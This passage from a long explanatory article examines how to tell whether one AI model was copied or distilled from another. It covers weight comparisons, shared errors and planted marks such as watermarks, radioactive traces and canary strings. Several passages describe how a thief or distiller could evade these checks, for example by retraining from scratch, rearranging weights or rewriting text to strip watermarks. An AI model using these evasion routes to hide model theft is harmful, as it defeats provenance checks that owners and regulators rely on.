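| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's measure, Phi was closer to both Solar and GLM than they were to each other. Nearly any two models would show the similarity he found, so it had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Solar's layers also resembled GLM's layers at other depths almost as much as those at the same depth (0.94 against 0.95), whereas a copy's layers would have clearly matched those at the same depth best. Sionic AI cautioned that normalisation weights alone cannot prove or rule out that one model was built from another, and recommended methods such as HuRef and REEF.

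Upstage had responded within a day. Digital Today reported that on January 2 its chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers. Kim said that normalisation weights would be similar in any two models, and that only about 80,000 (41%) of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's vocabulary were also in the other model's. Tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%, he said.

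One of Kim's arguments was as weak as Ko's. Ko had compared only the disputed weights, which make up about 0.0004% of the model, so his comparison could not support Kim's claim that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. On January 3 Ko apologised, saying he had gone public before further checks because the model was a matter of national interest.

### What training records can prove

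Upstage's records were a different kind of evidence from any similarity score. A training log lists the model's loss at each step, and checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. Together they can show which weights a training run started from. A model with random weights gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so with 196,000 tokens its loss is about ln(196,000), or 12.2. A run that began from GLM's weights would start with a much lower loss. If the developers had replaced the tokenizer, the loss would instead probably fall much faster than a new model's does. If the model was trained from scratch, its earliest checkpoints should show no relationship to GLM, and each later one should closely resemble the one before it.

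A log is a list of numbers, so a dishonest lab could invent one. A consistent series of checkpoints is much harder to fake. An auditor could pick a checkpoint at random, briefly continue training from it on the recorded data, and see whether the result approaches the next one. This would require access to the training data, which labs guard closely. Upstage presented its own records at its own event, which was not an audit. This mattered less because the weights of both models were public and outsiders could compare them. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao, concluded that Solar did not derive from GLM.

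Records like these address only the accusation that Upstage faced. A model trained from random weights can still learn from another model's answers, so a lab accused of distillation would also have to let others inspect its training data.

### Pangu and Composer 2

Another accusation based on weights remains in dispute. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as the "Honest AGI Community", argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that the Chinese company Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The Qwen model is not, so they believe Huawei converted it and then continued training it. Huawei denied the accusation.

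The accusers calculated the standard deviation of four tables of attention weights in each layer, then plotted how it changed from the first layer to the last for each kind of table. They standardised these curves and measured the correlation between models. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Similarities were also high for models known to be derived from others, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had converted from one of its own earlier models.

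The accusers avoided Ko's mistake by using correlation, but they reduced each table of weights to a single number. Two curves of a few dozen points can look alike just because the models have similar designs and training recipes. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which the accusers attributed to shared infrastructure and methods. That is close to Pangu's 0.927, and 12 models are too few to show how often unrelated models score so high. Pangu and the Qwen model also have different tokenizers. The accusers guess that Huawei replaced the mismatched entries with random numbers, but they offer no evidence.

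Pangu's score is a reason to investigate, and Huawei published the weights, so a better investigation is possible. Zhu and colleagues' second test works on models of different designs and compares individual hidden units, so a similar training recipe would be much less likely to produce a match.

The American company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that after users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor acknowledged that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* adds that Moonshot employees had found Composer's tokenizer identical to Kimi's and publicly questioned whether Cursor was complying with the licence. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and described its use of Kimi as part of "an authorized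 commercial partnership", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

Cursor had kept Composer's weights private, so outsiders could not compare them, but they correctly inferred the relationship from names and the tokenizer. An identical tokenizer is not conclusive evidence. Cisco leaves tokenizers out of its score because unrelated developers often use the same one, as the makers of the StableLM and Pythia models did.

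Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. That share does not measure Kimi's contribution to performance, because Cursor's own training may have depended on starting from a strong model. Nobody has published a comparison with a Composer trained from scratch.

### What a stolen weights file would leave behind

A stolen model run unchanged would have the same tokenizer and the same number and size of layers as the original, and the same next-token probabilities apart from tiny rounding differences. Light fine-tuning would change its style and name but leave the weights nearly identical. Matching a tokenizer that the owner had never published would be much stronger evidence of theft than matching Kimi's, which anyone could download.

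Retraining a model does little to hide that it was built from another. Zhu and colleagues still recognised Llemma after further training equal to more than a third of the original pre-training, so a thief who relied on retraining would have to spend much of the money the theft had saved. Rearranging the weights is easy and defeats simple comparisons, but the better tests can still detect a copy. Hardly anyone has tried these tests on the largest models or against people determined to evade them. Cisco's reference collection goes up to models of a little over 70 billion weights, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* lists larger models and adversarial fine-tuning as open problems.

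The thief's best option would be to train a new model, from a fresh random start, on the stolen model's complete probabilities and reasoning, which anyone with the file can read. The new model's weights would be independent of the stolen ones, so only its answers or evidence of the break-in could reveal the theft. Training it would cost far more than copying a file.

All the tests on weights require both models' weight files. Without them, a tester would need the full list of probabilities that each model gives for the next token, which APIs usually withhold. Zeng and colleagues propose that owners turn HuRef's measurements into an image and publish it with a cryptographic proof that they calculated it honestly. A tester could then compare two images without seeing either model's weights, but a thief could refuse to take part.

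If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can run the test alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their own weights and can download the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They have publicly accused Chinese labs of extracting answers and reasoning from their models, but not of building those open-weight models on stolen weights. This is mild evidence against such a theft, since a match would be far more persuasive than anything the companies have published. But the companies may not have run the test, and they can't run it on a model that a rival keeps private.

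No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights, and Toner's list of thefts included none. The closest case among the published tests is Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from its weights that Mistral had built it from Meta's Llama 2.

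## Do shared mistakes and odd details prove copying?

Few outsiders have the weights of both models in a dispute, so they usually compare the models' behavior. Two models may give the same wrong answer or share an odd detail that nobody would choose on purpose, and accusers often present such matches as proof. How much a match proves depends on how often it would occur between independently developed models.

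### Tracing copies by their errors

Scholars who edit ancient and medieval texts faced this problem long before software existed. The author's original is usually lost, leaving only handwritten copies of copies. A correct reading shared by two copies reveals nothing about descent, because any careful copyist would have kept it, so editors group copies by shared errors. The German classicist Paul Maas called the useful ones indicative errors, by analogy with the index fossils that geologists use to identify periods of the earth's history, according to the University of Antwerp's *error (indicative)*.

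According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, a good indicative error is one that several copyists would not easily make independently and that a later copyist could not easily correct. The university's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from three manuscripts of Thomas Aquinas's commentary on a book about the divine names. One has *omnia existentia* ("all existing things"), which the sense requires, while the other two have *divina* ("divine") instead of *omnia*. If further errors show that neither of these two descends from the other, both probably go back to a lost copy that already contained the mistake.

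But a copyist halfway through a book about divine names might write *divina* by mistake without copying it from another manuscript. Editors call this polygenesis, which the University of Helsinki's *Polygenesis* defines as the same error arising independently in different places. It is hard to tell in advance which errors could not arise this way, so some scholars treat significance as a matter of degree and give each error a weight. A copyist who worked from two manuscripts could also mix the errors of both, which makes the manuscripts' family tree unreliable. Language models resemble that copyist, since each learns from text by millions of writers, including other models.

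### Common errors in court

American judges adopted the same rule in disputes between publishers. In *List Pub. Co. v. Keller* (1887), the federal circuit court for the Southern District of New York compared two directories of New York's fashionable society. *The List* had about 6,000 names. The later *Social Register* had about 3,500, more than 2,800 of which were also in *The List*. Picking 3,500 people at random from the 313,000 in the general city directory would have matched only about 67 names in *The List*. But both publishers were looking for the same fashionable people, and the judge called the overlap, taken alone, "quite inconclusive".

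Thirty-nine errors from *The List* that reappeared in the *Social Register* persuaded the judge. They included misprints, wrong addresses, dead people and people who had never existed. He held that such errors create a presumption of copying that only clear evidence can overcome. The defendant said he had worked from private visiting lists. The judge answered that the defendant should have produced those lists or explained why he could not, and granted a preliminary injunction against the identical parts.

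CALI's casebook *Exclusive Rights of the Copyright Owner and Infringement* explains that plaintiffs in most copyright cases have no direct evidence of copying, so they have to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A very odd similarity can make up for weak evidence of access. In *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co* (1946), the Second Circuit wrote that a single brief musical phrase might be enough to prove copying if it was too idiosyncratic for coincidence. The tune in that case was not original enough, and both composers could have adapted it from Dvořák.

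Access and similarity can also support an inference of misappropriation in trade-secret law, as the Federal Circuit agreed in May 2026 in *Insulet Corp. v. EOFlow, Co. Ltd*. A jury had found that EOFlow took four secrets from Insulet, which makes an insulin pump, through former Insulet employees. The appeals court overturned the verdict, with one judge dissenting, because Insulet had sued too late. An owner has three years to sue from when it should have discovered the misappropriation, and Insulet had known enough about access and similarity before August 2020. A lab that recognises its own secret in a competitor's product therefore can't safely wait for complete proof before suing.

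The accused company can answer with evidence of its own work. In 1981 the engineer Larry Moore sent a consultant for Kulicke & Soffa a paper on connecting the tiny wires in computer chips. The company, which makes machines that do this, told him it was not interested, but he later found it using a technique he thought was his. In *Moore v. Kulicke & Soffa Industries, Inc* (2003), the Third Circuit reasoned that a company that develops a technique independently has not "used" anybody's secret. Under Pennsylvania law, the company had to produce some evidence of independent development, and Moore then had to convince the jury that it had not happened. Moore objected that the company should bear the burden of proof because it held the records. The court called the question close and found no consensus among other courts.

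It also cited a treatise that distinguishes between defendants by skill. A court will probably presume that a company took a process if it lacks the training to develop the process itself, but the plaintiff may have to prove the taking if the company has substantial capacity to develop it. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish original research, would be in the second group.

Proving that a defendant had access to a trade secret does not prove that the defendant used it. In *Sargent Fletcher, Inc. v. Able*, a dispute over a hose reel system, a California jury decided that Able had access to a trade secret but had not used it. According to GMSR, the law firm on the winning side, the appeals court agreed that the plaintiff must prove there was no independent development.

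### Cisco's code in Huawei's routers

In January 2003 Cisco sued its Chinese competitor Huawei over the software in Huawei's routers. Cisco alleged that the software contained text strings, file names and bugs identical to its own, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cisco sues Chinese IT giant over copyright and patents*. CRN's *Cisco Sues Huawei In Patent, Copyright Dispute* (2003) adds that the alleged copying included Cisco test code that did nothing in the finished product. Programmers working independently on the same task may write similar code, but they have no reason to reproduce each other's bugs or leftover tests.

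In March 2003 Huawei conceded that it had used some of Cisco's code. Cisco claimed that up to 1.5 million lines had been copied, but Huawei said the copying was accidental and much smaller, according to Silicon Republic's *3Com JV partner admits copying Cisco code* (2003). A neutral expert then compared the two companies' source code and reported in June 2004.

The companies later gave contradictory accounts of the result. A Huawei executive said that the review had found no infringement, and that the disputed code came from a third party and was already available on the internet. Cisco replied by publishing excerpts from the report about strcmp, a small routine that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. C programs commonly include such a routine, and a commenter on Cisco's page wondered why anybody would steal it.

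The expert relied partly on the routine's comments and spacing, which a computer ignores and a programmer can write in any way. These matched exactly, so the expert concluded that Huawei had electronically copied Cisco's code, and called the nearly identical routines "beyond coincidence". Huawei's developers had also made the same functional choice as Cisco, although they had many alternatives, including three routines of their own.

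Identical comments alone would not refute Huawei's explanation, since two companies that copied the same public file would both have its comments. But the expert named Cisco's own file as the source. Cisco chose the excerpts, but the expert explicitly found copying. That finding covers two library files, far less than 1.5 million lines, and the excerpts include nothing about the alleged bugs.

### Llama 3-V and the bamboo slips

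The clearest AI example is Llama 3-V, a model that interprets images as well as text. Three developers released it on May 29, 2024, and the case ended in an apology. Two of them, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, were Stanford undergraduates, and the third, Mustafa Aljadery, was not from Stanford. They said $500 was enough to train a model that surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4V, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

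Users soon noticed that Llama 3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up ModelBest and Tsinghua University. The code had nearly the same structure, with some variables renamed. Some similarity was innocent because both teams had started from Meta's open Llama 3, as TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* points out. But Llama 3-V also had MiniCPM's tokenizer, including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had just defined. The Llama 3-V developers at first said that their work came earlier and that they had reused only a tokenizer.

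On June 2 ModelBest reported a test result that was much harder to explain without copying. The MiniCPM team had spent months scanning and hand-labelling Chinese characters from Tsinghua's collection of bamboo slips, which date from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). It had trained its model on this data without publishing it, yet Llama 3-V could read the characters too. According to SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, ModelBest's chief scientist, Liu Zhiyuan, told Xinhua that "even the error examples are the same". Another team could have trained a model to read such characters from its own images, but that model would have made different mistakes.

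The only error counts come from *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5*, a post on the programming blog Java Tech Enthusiast that does not explain who measured them or how. On 1,000 images of slips, Llama 3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, and both were wrong on 182 of the same images. If their errors were unrelated, two models with those error rates would both be wrong on about 46 images (1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194). Any model will struggle with a faint or rare character, so the excess is not decisive evidence of copying.

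The identical readings are better evidence. The blog reports that the two models gave the same answer for 870 images (87%). Both were right on 752 of these, so they must have given the same wrong answer on the other 118. That is 65% of the 182 images that both misread, even though each image could have been misread as any of a great many characters.

The blog also describes an experiment that points to copied weights rather than distillation. Adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama 3-V.

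On June 3 Sharma and Garg apologised and said they would withdraw the model. They said that Aljadery had written the code and that they had failed to verify its originality. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* quotes their admission that the architecture was "very similar". Anyone could download MiniCPM, and the wrong was presenting it as original work without credit. The shared errors are therefore evidence of where the model came from but not of theft.

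### How often unrelated models make the same mistake

Llama 3-V's errors were informative because the data was private. That reason does not apply to errors on public tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share such errors, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

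| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The last column is calculated as if models chose at random among the wrong options whenever they erred. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two such models would agree a third of the time when both were wrong. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM, agreed more often than random choice would produce.

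Some of the models come from the same company, which explains part of the agreement. Kim and colleagues estimated that on Hugging Face, a shared developer raises agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. Two average models that share neither still agree about 40% of the time.

Models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues' estimates for HELM imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Sharing a developer raises that figure by only 2 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found this trend, and found that instruction tuning strengthens it. A shared mistake is therefore weaker evidence of copying when the models are very capable, as they usually are in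 accusations of copying.

Unrelated models can agree even more often on a specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models miss the same question on Colombian law, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The errors are so similar that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

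The most likely cause of shared mistakes between independently developed models is that developers collect much the same public web pages, so their models learn the same popular misconceptions. Multiple-choice tests increase the overlap because their writers include wrong options meant to tempt test-takers. Developers also train towards the same benchmarks. If an answer key is wrong, good models that choose the correct answer will appear to share an error, which may be partly why accuracy and agreement rise together. Labs may also buy training examples from the same suppliers, so a contractor's mistake can reach several models without any copying between them. Nobody has published a measure of how often contractors' mistakes spread this way.

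Shared errors are still some evidence of lineage. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, could sort models into families from their wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' data, two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More surprisingly, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the American company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Both missed about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100 questions, and their answers differed on about four of these, far too few for two independent models. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A licence, a shared base model or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records could explain the match, and the percentage cannot distinguish between these explanations.

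The right baseline for a disputed pair of models is how often unrelated models of similar ability agree on the same questions. If the baseline is random choice instead, nearly any two models will look like copies.

### Choices that many engineers would make

The same reasoning applies to the design of a model. EIP's *PQ Systems Europe Ltd & Anor v Aughton & Anor* describes a 2023 English case about a programmer, Mr Aughton, who kept the source code of a product called ProSPC after he resigned. He said his new program resembled it because he had written both in his own "idiosyncratic style". But the similarities extended to parts that could have been in any order, and neither side's expert could think of a technical reason for the match. The judge found that Aughton had copied those parts, although this did not prove that he had copied a substantial part of ProSPC.

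Most similarities between the architectures of AI models have technical reasons. Developers train on chips with similar limits on memory and speed, and many settle on the same sizes and the same kinds of layer. Good designs also spread through publication. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek published in 2024, so Moonshot did not need to steal it. Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) reports that some programmers complained in late 2023 that Kai-Fu Lee's AI company had taken its model's architecture from Meta's Llama. Meta had published that architecture, so the similarity did not show that the company had used Llama's weights. Comparing the two models' weights could have tested that.

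In a trade-secret case, a court would exclude shared features that are not new. Mondaq's *More Than Mere Access and Similarity Necessary to Establish Use* reports an appeal in which a Dr. Stratienko accused the company Cordis of using his design. He lost because he had not identified what was new in it, and the court counted only "relevant, innovative features, not all possible congruence". An accuser who points out that two labs both use mixture-of-experts models has the same problem. An unpublished training method that appears in a competitor's code would be much better evidence.

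Tokenizer glitches are arbitrary details, but models can also come to share them lawfully. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from one collection of text and may train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection but almost absent from the second gets its own token, but the model hardly learns what the token means. Early GPT models could not reliably repeat certain Reddit usernames for this reason. Two models that fail on the same strings almost certainly use the same tokenizer, because two teams would not produce the same set of poorly learned tokens by chance. However, OpenAI has published its tokenizers, so anyone can use them.

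A shared glitch is also poor evidence of distillation, and points instead to a common tokenizer or common weights. The student receives the teacher's answers as ordinary text and divides them up with its own tokenizer, so it does not inherit the teacher's badly learned tokens. Even MiniCPM's newly defined symbols showed only that the Llama 3-V developers had used its tokenizer, which made the bamboo slips important further evidence.

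### Ten common errors or one private one

Suppose that an investigator suspects one model of being a lightly altered copy of another, and that one in ten comparable models is such a copy, so the odds are 1:9. The investigator finds ten questions on a public test to which both models give the same wrong answer. From the HELM figures, a close relative might repeat each wrong answer 97% of the time and an unrelated strong model 74% of the time. Each shared error then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.74, or 1.31. If the ten errors were separate pieces of evidence, the ratios would multiply:

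1.31¹⁰ ≈ 15

Ten shared wrong answers would raise the probability of copying from 10% to 62% if they were independent, but they probably aren't. If they all come from three popular misconceptions, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.31³, or 2.3, and the probability is 20%. The investigator may also have gone looking for matches. If both models missed the same 100 questions, an unrelated pair would share about 74 wrong answers and a copy about 97. The investigator could find ten in either case, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of 1. The investigator would have to report the results for all 100 questions.

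Suppose instead that the investigator has a single misread character from an unpublished collection such as the bamboo slips, and the suspect misreads it in the same way. By the blog's counts, Llama 3-V repeated 118 of MiniCPM's 194 errors exactly, or 61%. If a model that never saw the data would give the same wrong reading 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 61 and the probability of copying rises to 87%. The investigator has to choose the character before testing the suspect, because at that 1% rate an unrelated model would match about two of the 194 errors by chance.

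The 1% is an assumption, and it depends on the data having stayed private. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the suspect's developer obtained the same labelled images without copying the model, perhaps from a shared supplier, and that its model would then repeat the error as often as a copy would. The chance of a match without copying becomes

0.1 × 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.07

and the likelihood ratio falls from 61 to about 9, which leaves the probability of copying near 50%. The owner of the data could restore much of the lost weight by showing who had received it. After a breach like the one at Mercor, the owner could not do this, because a match might mean that the developer had trained on stolen data without ever touching the other model.

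## Can a lab plant a mark that a copier would carry away?

The misread bamboo slips were good evidence only because the MiniCPM team happened to have unpublished data. Mapmakers and publishers have long planted false details to catch copiers. A mapmaker draws a street that doesn't exist, or an editor adds an entry about an invented person, and then waits to see who else prints it. An invented street is stronger evidence of copying than a misspelled street name, because two honest surveyors could make the same spelling mistake independently but wouldn't draw a street that isn't there.

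A planted falsehood can prove copying without proving that the copying was wrongful. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas company, put invented listings in its telephone directory, and four of them appeared in a directory published by its competitor Feist. This showed that Feist had copied, but in 1991 the Supreme Court ruled in Feist's favor because an alphabetical list of names and numbers is not original enough for copyright.

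Someone who repeats a planted falsehood can also have an innocent explanation. In the 1930s the mapmaker General Drafting invented a hamlet in New York State called Agloe. By the usual account, when Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, Rand McNally could answer that the place was real, because somebody had built a store there and named it after the hamlet on General Drafting's map.

### How a watermark gets into a text

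AI developers plant their marks in choices of wording that hardly matter, because false statements in a chatbot's answers would mislead its customers. In a scheme that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023, a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a green list and a red list, so the split changes whenever those tokens do. The model scores every possible next token, and the watermark adds a bonus δ to each green token's score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. If the model were choosing between one green and one red token that were equally likely, a bonus of 2 would raise the green token's probability from 50% to 88%.

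Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text:

z = (N − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

N is the number of green tokens, L is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is one half, chance would produce about 5,000 green tokens in a text of 10,000, and the denominator, which is the standard deviation, is 50. A count of 5,600 therefore gives a z of 12. Without a watermark, the probability of a count at least that high is about 2 in 10³³. In a reply of 200 tokens, the same 56% share gives a z of only 1.7, and chance produces a z at least that high about one time in 22.

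### The trace in a student

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked text carries a detectable trace of the watermark. Watermarked text uses certain words after certain others slightly more often than normal, and a model fine-tuned on it learns some of these patterns without access to the watermark key.

To test a suspect, the owner gives it the beginnings of many texts and measures how much probability it places on green tokens as the next word. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, calculate the p-value as

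p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

where n is the number of text beginnings and g is the average green probability. If γ is 50% and a student averages 51.5% over 10,000 beginnings, p is 0.011. A tiny shift is enough to raise suspicion, but it is nowhere near as conclusive as the z of 12 above.

Unlike a comparison of style, this test needs no control models, and the tester can limit the rate of false alarms in advance. An independent model may write like Claude for many reasons, but there is no reason for it to favor words selected by a random secret key. When Xu and colleagues ran the test on 100 student models trained on unmarked text, false alarms were no more common than the formula allows.

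### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The Maryland scheme gives every green word the same bonus, even a word that barely fits the sentence. Xu and colleagues put the mark where a student is most likely to absorb it. The owner does not know which student will train on the answers, so a small open model serves as a stand-in. At each step the stand-in estimates the probability q of every possible next token, and G is the total for the green ones. The owner then changes each token's score in proportion to

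q × (1 − G) if the token is green, and −q × G if it is red.

If the stand-in gives "so" a probability of 40%, "thus" 30% and "ergo" 1%, only "thus" is red, and G is 50%, the adjustments are +0.20, −0.15 and +0.005. The teacher becomes much more likely to choose "so" and less likely to choose "thus", while "ergo" is almost unaffected. The researchers derived the rule by estimating how much training on each candidate word would raise the stand-in's probability of choosing green words.

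The researchers used a teacher model with 7 billion weights to answer 7,473 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 8,192 conversation prompts (OASST1) and 674 programming tasks (MBPP), then fine-tuned student models with 3 billion weights on the answers. On all three sets, the new method left a stronger trace than the Maryland scheme for the same loss of quality. In one comparison on the mathematics problems, where the teacher was equally accurate under both schemes, the p-value was 0.01 for the new method and 0.09 for the Maryland scheme.

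A larger experiment used 100 marked and 100 unmarked students for each method. In its most realistic condition, the testers could see only the student's answers, and the student came from a different model family than the stand-in. With the threshold set so that no unmarked student was flagged, the new method caught 55% of the marked students and the Maryland scheme caught 24%. Even with no false alarms among 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, so the new method's likelihood ratio may be as low as 18. That is still far higher than the ratio of 2.6 for the uncalibrated style test by Rawat and colleagues.

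Marking makes the teacher's answers much worse. At the strength used in that experiment, the teacher solved only 67% of the mathematics problems. A weaker mark left it near 80% and a stronger one near 40%, with more mistakes and repetition in the answers. No company would sell these answers to ordinary customers, so Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the traffic they suspect. A distiller that uses several accounts would then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. The trace faded as the marked share fell, and neither method left much of a trace when that share was small.

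Testing the student on the exact answers it trained on made the trace detectable at much lower shares. Xu and colleagues consider this less practical because owners rarely have a student's training data. But a provider that had kept its replies to the suspicious accounts would already have a good part of it.

Independent researchers posted a different idea on an online forum in 2026. They trained a teacher to nudge the probabilities of 256 tokens in a secret pattern whenever particular neurons were active. They detected the pattern in a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but not in one trained only on its text, as an API distiller's student would be. This early test used a single pair of small models from the same family.

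### Marks in the weights themselves

A thief with a model's weights could run the model without the watermarking step, so an owner who fears theft has to train the mark into the weights. The owner can teach the model a fixed, odd reply to a secret question, which is the closest AI equivalent of an invented street on a map. Someone distilling the model from its outputs would not copy this mark, because they would never ask the question. Even in a stolen copy, further training can break the exact reply.

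*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) studies another way to plant a mark, in which the owner trains the model to watermark its text only for one kind of request, such as anything in French. To check a suspect service, the owner sends it 1,000 French requests and looks for the watermark in the pooled answers. An earlier version of this method lowered a Llama model's accuracy on French benchmarks only from 64% to 61%. But when Hwang and colleagues had the model write stories in French, its score from an AI judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10, so honest French-speaking users would get worse writing.

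Their remedy gives the bonus only to green words that the model already rated almost as highly as its first choice. This makes the mark much sparser, which is acceptable because the owner can combine evidence from 1,000 answers. On the same Llama model, the marked text was only 2% to 4% more surprising to an outside model than unmarked text. The earlier method more than doubled that measure, even with a weaker bonus. The sparser mark remained detectable after the researchers compressed the model and trained it further.

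### Decoy documents and canary strings

Stolen files and secrets need a different kind of trap. A lab can leave a login key that no employee has reason to use, so any use of it means an intruder has been inside. It can also put a false training recipe among the real ones, with an arbitrary setting that nobody would arrive at independently. Finding that setting in a competitor's code would show that the competitor had used the file. Few other methods could reveal that a lab had used an algorithmic secret. However, a careful thief might test the odd setting, find that it does nothing and drop it, or take only the idea and write new code.

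A canary string is a long random sequence that a dataset's owner puts in the data. A model that can complete the string from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on text containing it, because sixteen random hexadecimal digits can form about 18 billion billion sequences. But that text may not have come from the dataset itself. BIG-bench, a public collection of AI tests, carries a canary so that developers can filter its files out of their training data, and a model that can complete it may have trained on any web page that quotes it. A string from an unpublished dataset is much better evidence of a leak. A supplier that serves several labs could also put a different string in each customer's copy to show whose copy leaked.

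A model may have trained on the data without memorising the canary string. Xu and colleagues point out that models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occur often. An owner would therefore have to repeat the canary many times, which would make it easier for a thief to find and delete.

### Bessent's "watermarks"

On July 21, 2026, days after the release of Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models", according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. MeriTalk reported that he raised the possibility of sanctions and described the alleged theft as distillation. He did not name the companies or offer technical evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce answered that such American accusations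 "lack factual basis".

If he meant planted marks, this would be stronger evidence of copying than anything the accusers have published. But a provider would have had to plant them. Claude Fable 5, the alleged teacher of K3, came out in June. Anthropic's text watermark is for models launched after August 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), and in mid-August Anthropic was still working on adding it to older models, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI had a text watermark ready in 2024 but had not released it, partly for fear of losing users, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*.

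Google was the exception because it had shown watermarked text to some Gemini users for a study it published in 2024. A Chinese model could in principle have picked up a trace of the watermark, but only someone with Google's key could have found it, and Bessent did not mention a test for it.

A provider might also have secretly marked suspicious traffic and told the government. It would have good reason to keep the mark secret, since distillers would otherwise look for it. But seven weeks later, the agencies' advisory accusing Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5 did not mention a watermark in its passage on the company.

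Bessent more likely meant fingerprints, such as K3 calling itself Claude, examples of which users had been posting that week. PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over ‘IP Theft’ by Chinese AI Labs* (2026) compares his remark to the Getty Images watermark, a visible logo on stock photographs that AI image generators learned to reproduce. A "watermark" in that looser sense is an accident of training, and using the word for K3's wrong name makes the evidence sound far more conclusive than it is.

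### Rewriting, and marked text on the web

Distillers can try to remove a watermark before training. Anthropic says that light editing will probably not remove its mark completely but that replacing every word will. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that having another model rewrite the text could lower its quality, because the rewriter cannot identify which words carry the mark and has to change many of them. The United Nations University describes a more selective technique that rewrites mainly the words that were hardest to predict, which removes most of the mark while keeping the meaning. Anthropic plans to offer a detection service, which a distiller could use to check whether its rewritten data still carried the mark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a student model could gain its teacher's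 skills without inheriting the mark.

Claude's watermark is also weakest in code, where distillers have been most active. The watermark uses the key and the preceding words, in place of a random number, to choose between equally good options, and it does not add a bonus to any word. Code offers few such choices outside its comments. Anthropic's February accusations against Moonshot and MiniMax were largely about coding.

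Innocent matches will become more common as marked text spreads. EU rules have required new AI systems to mark their output since August 2, and systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that several large providers have adopted text watermarks in response. A company that has Claude translate a press release will publish marked text, even though a person wrote the original. A future model might pick up a faint Claude watermark from ordinary web pages like these.

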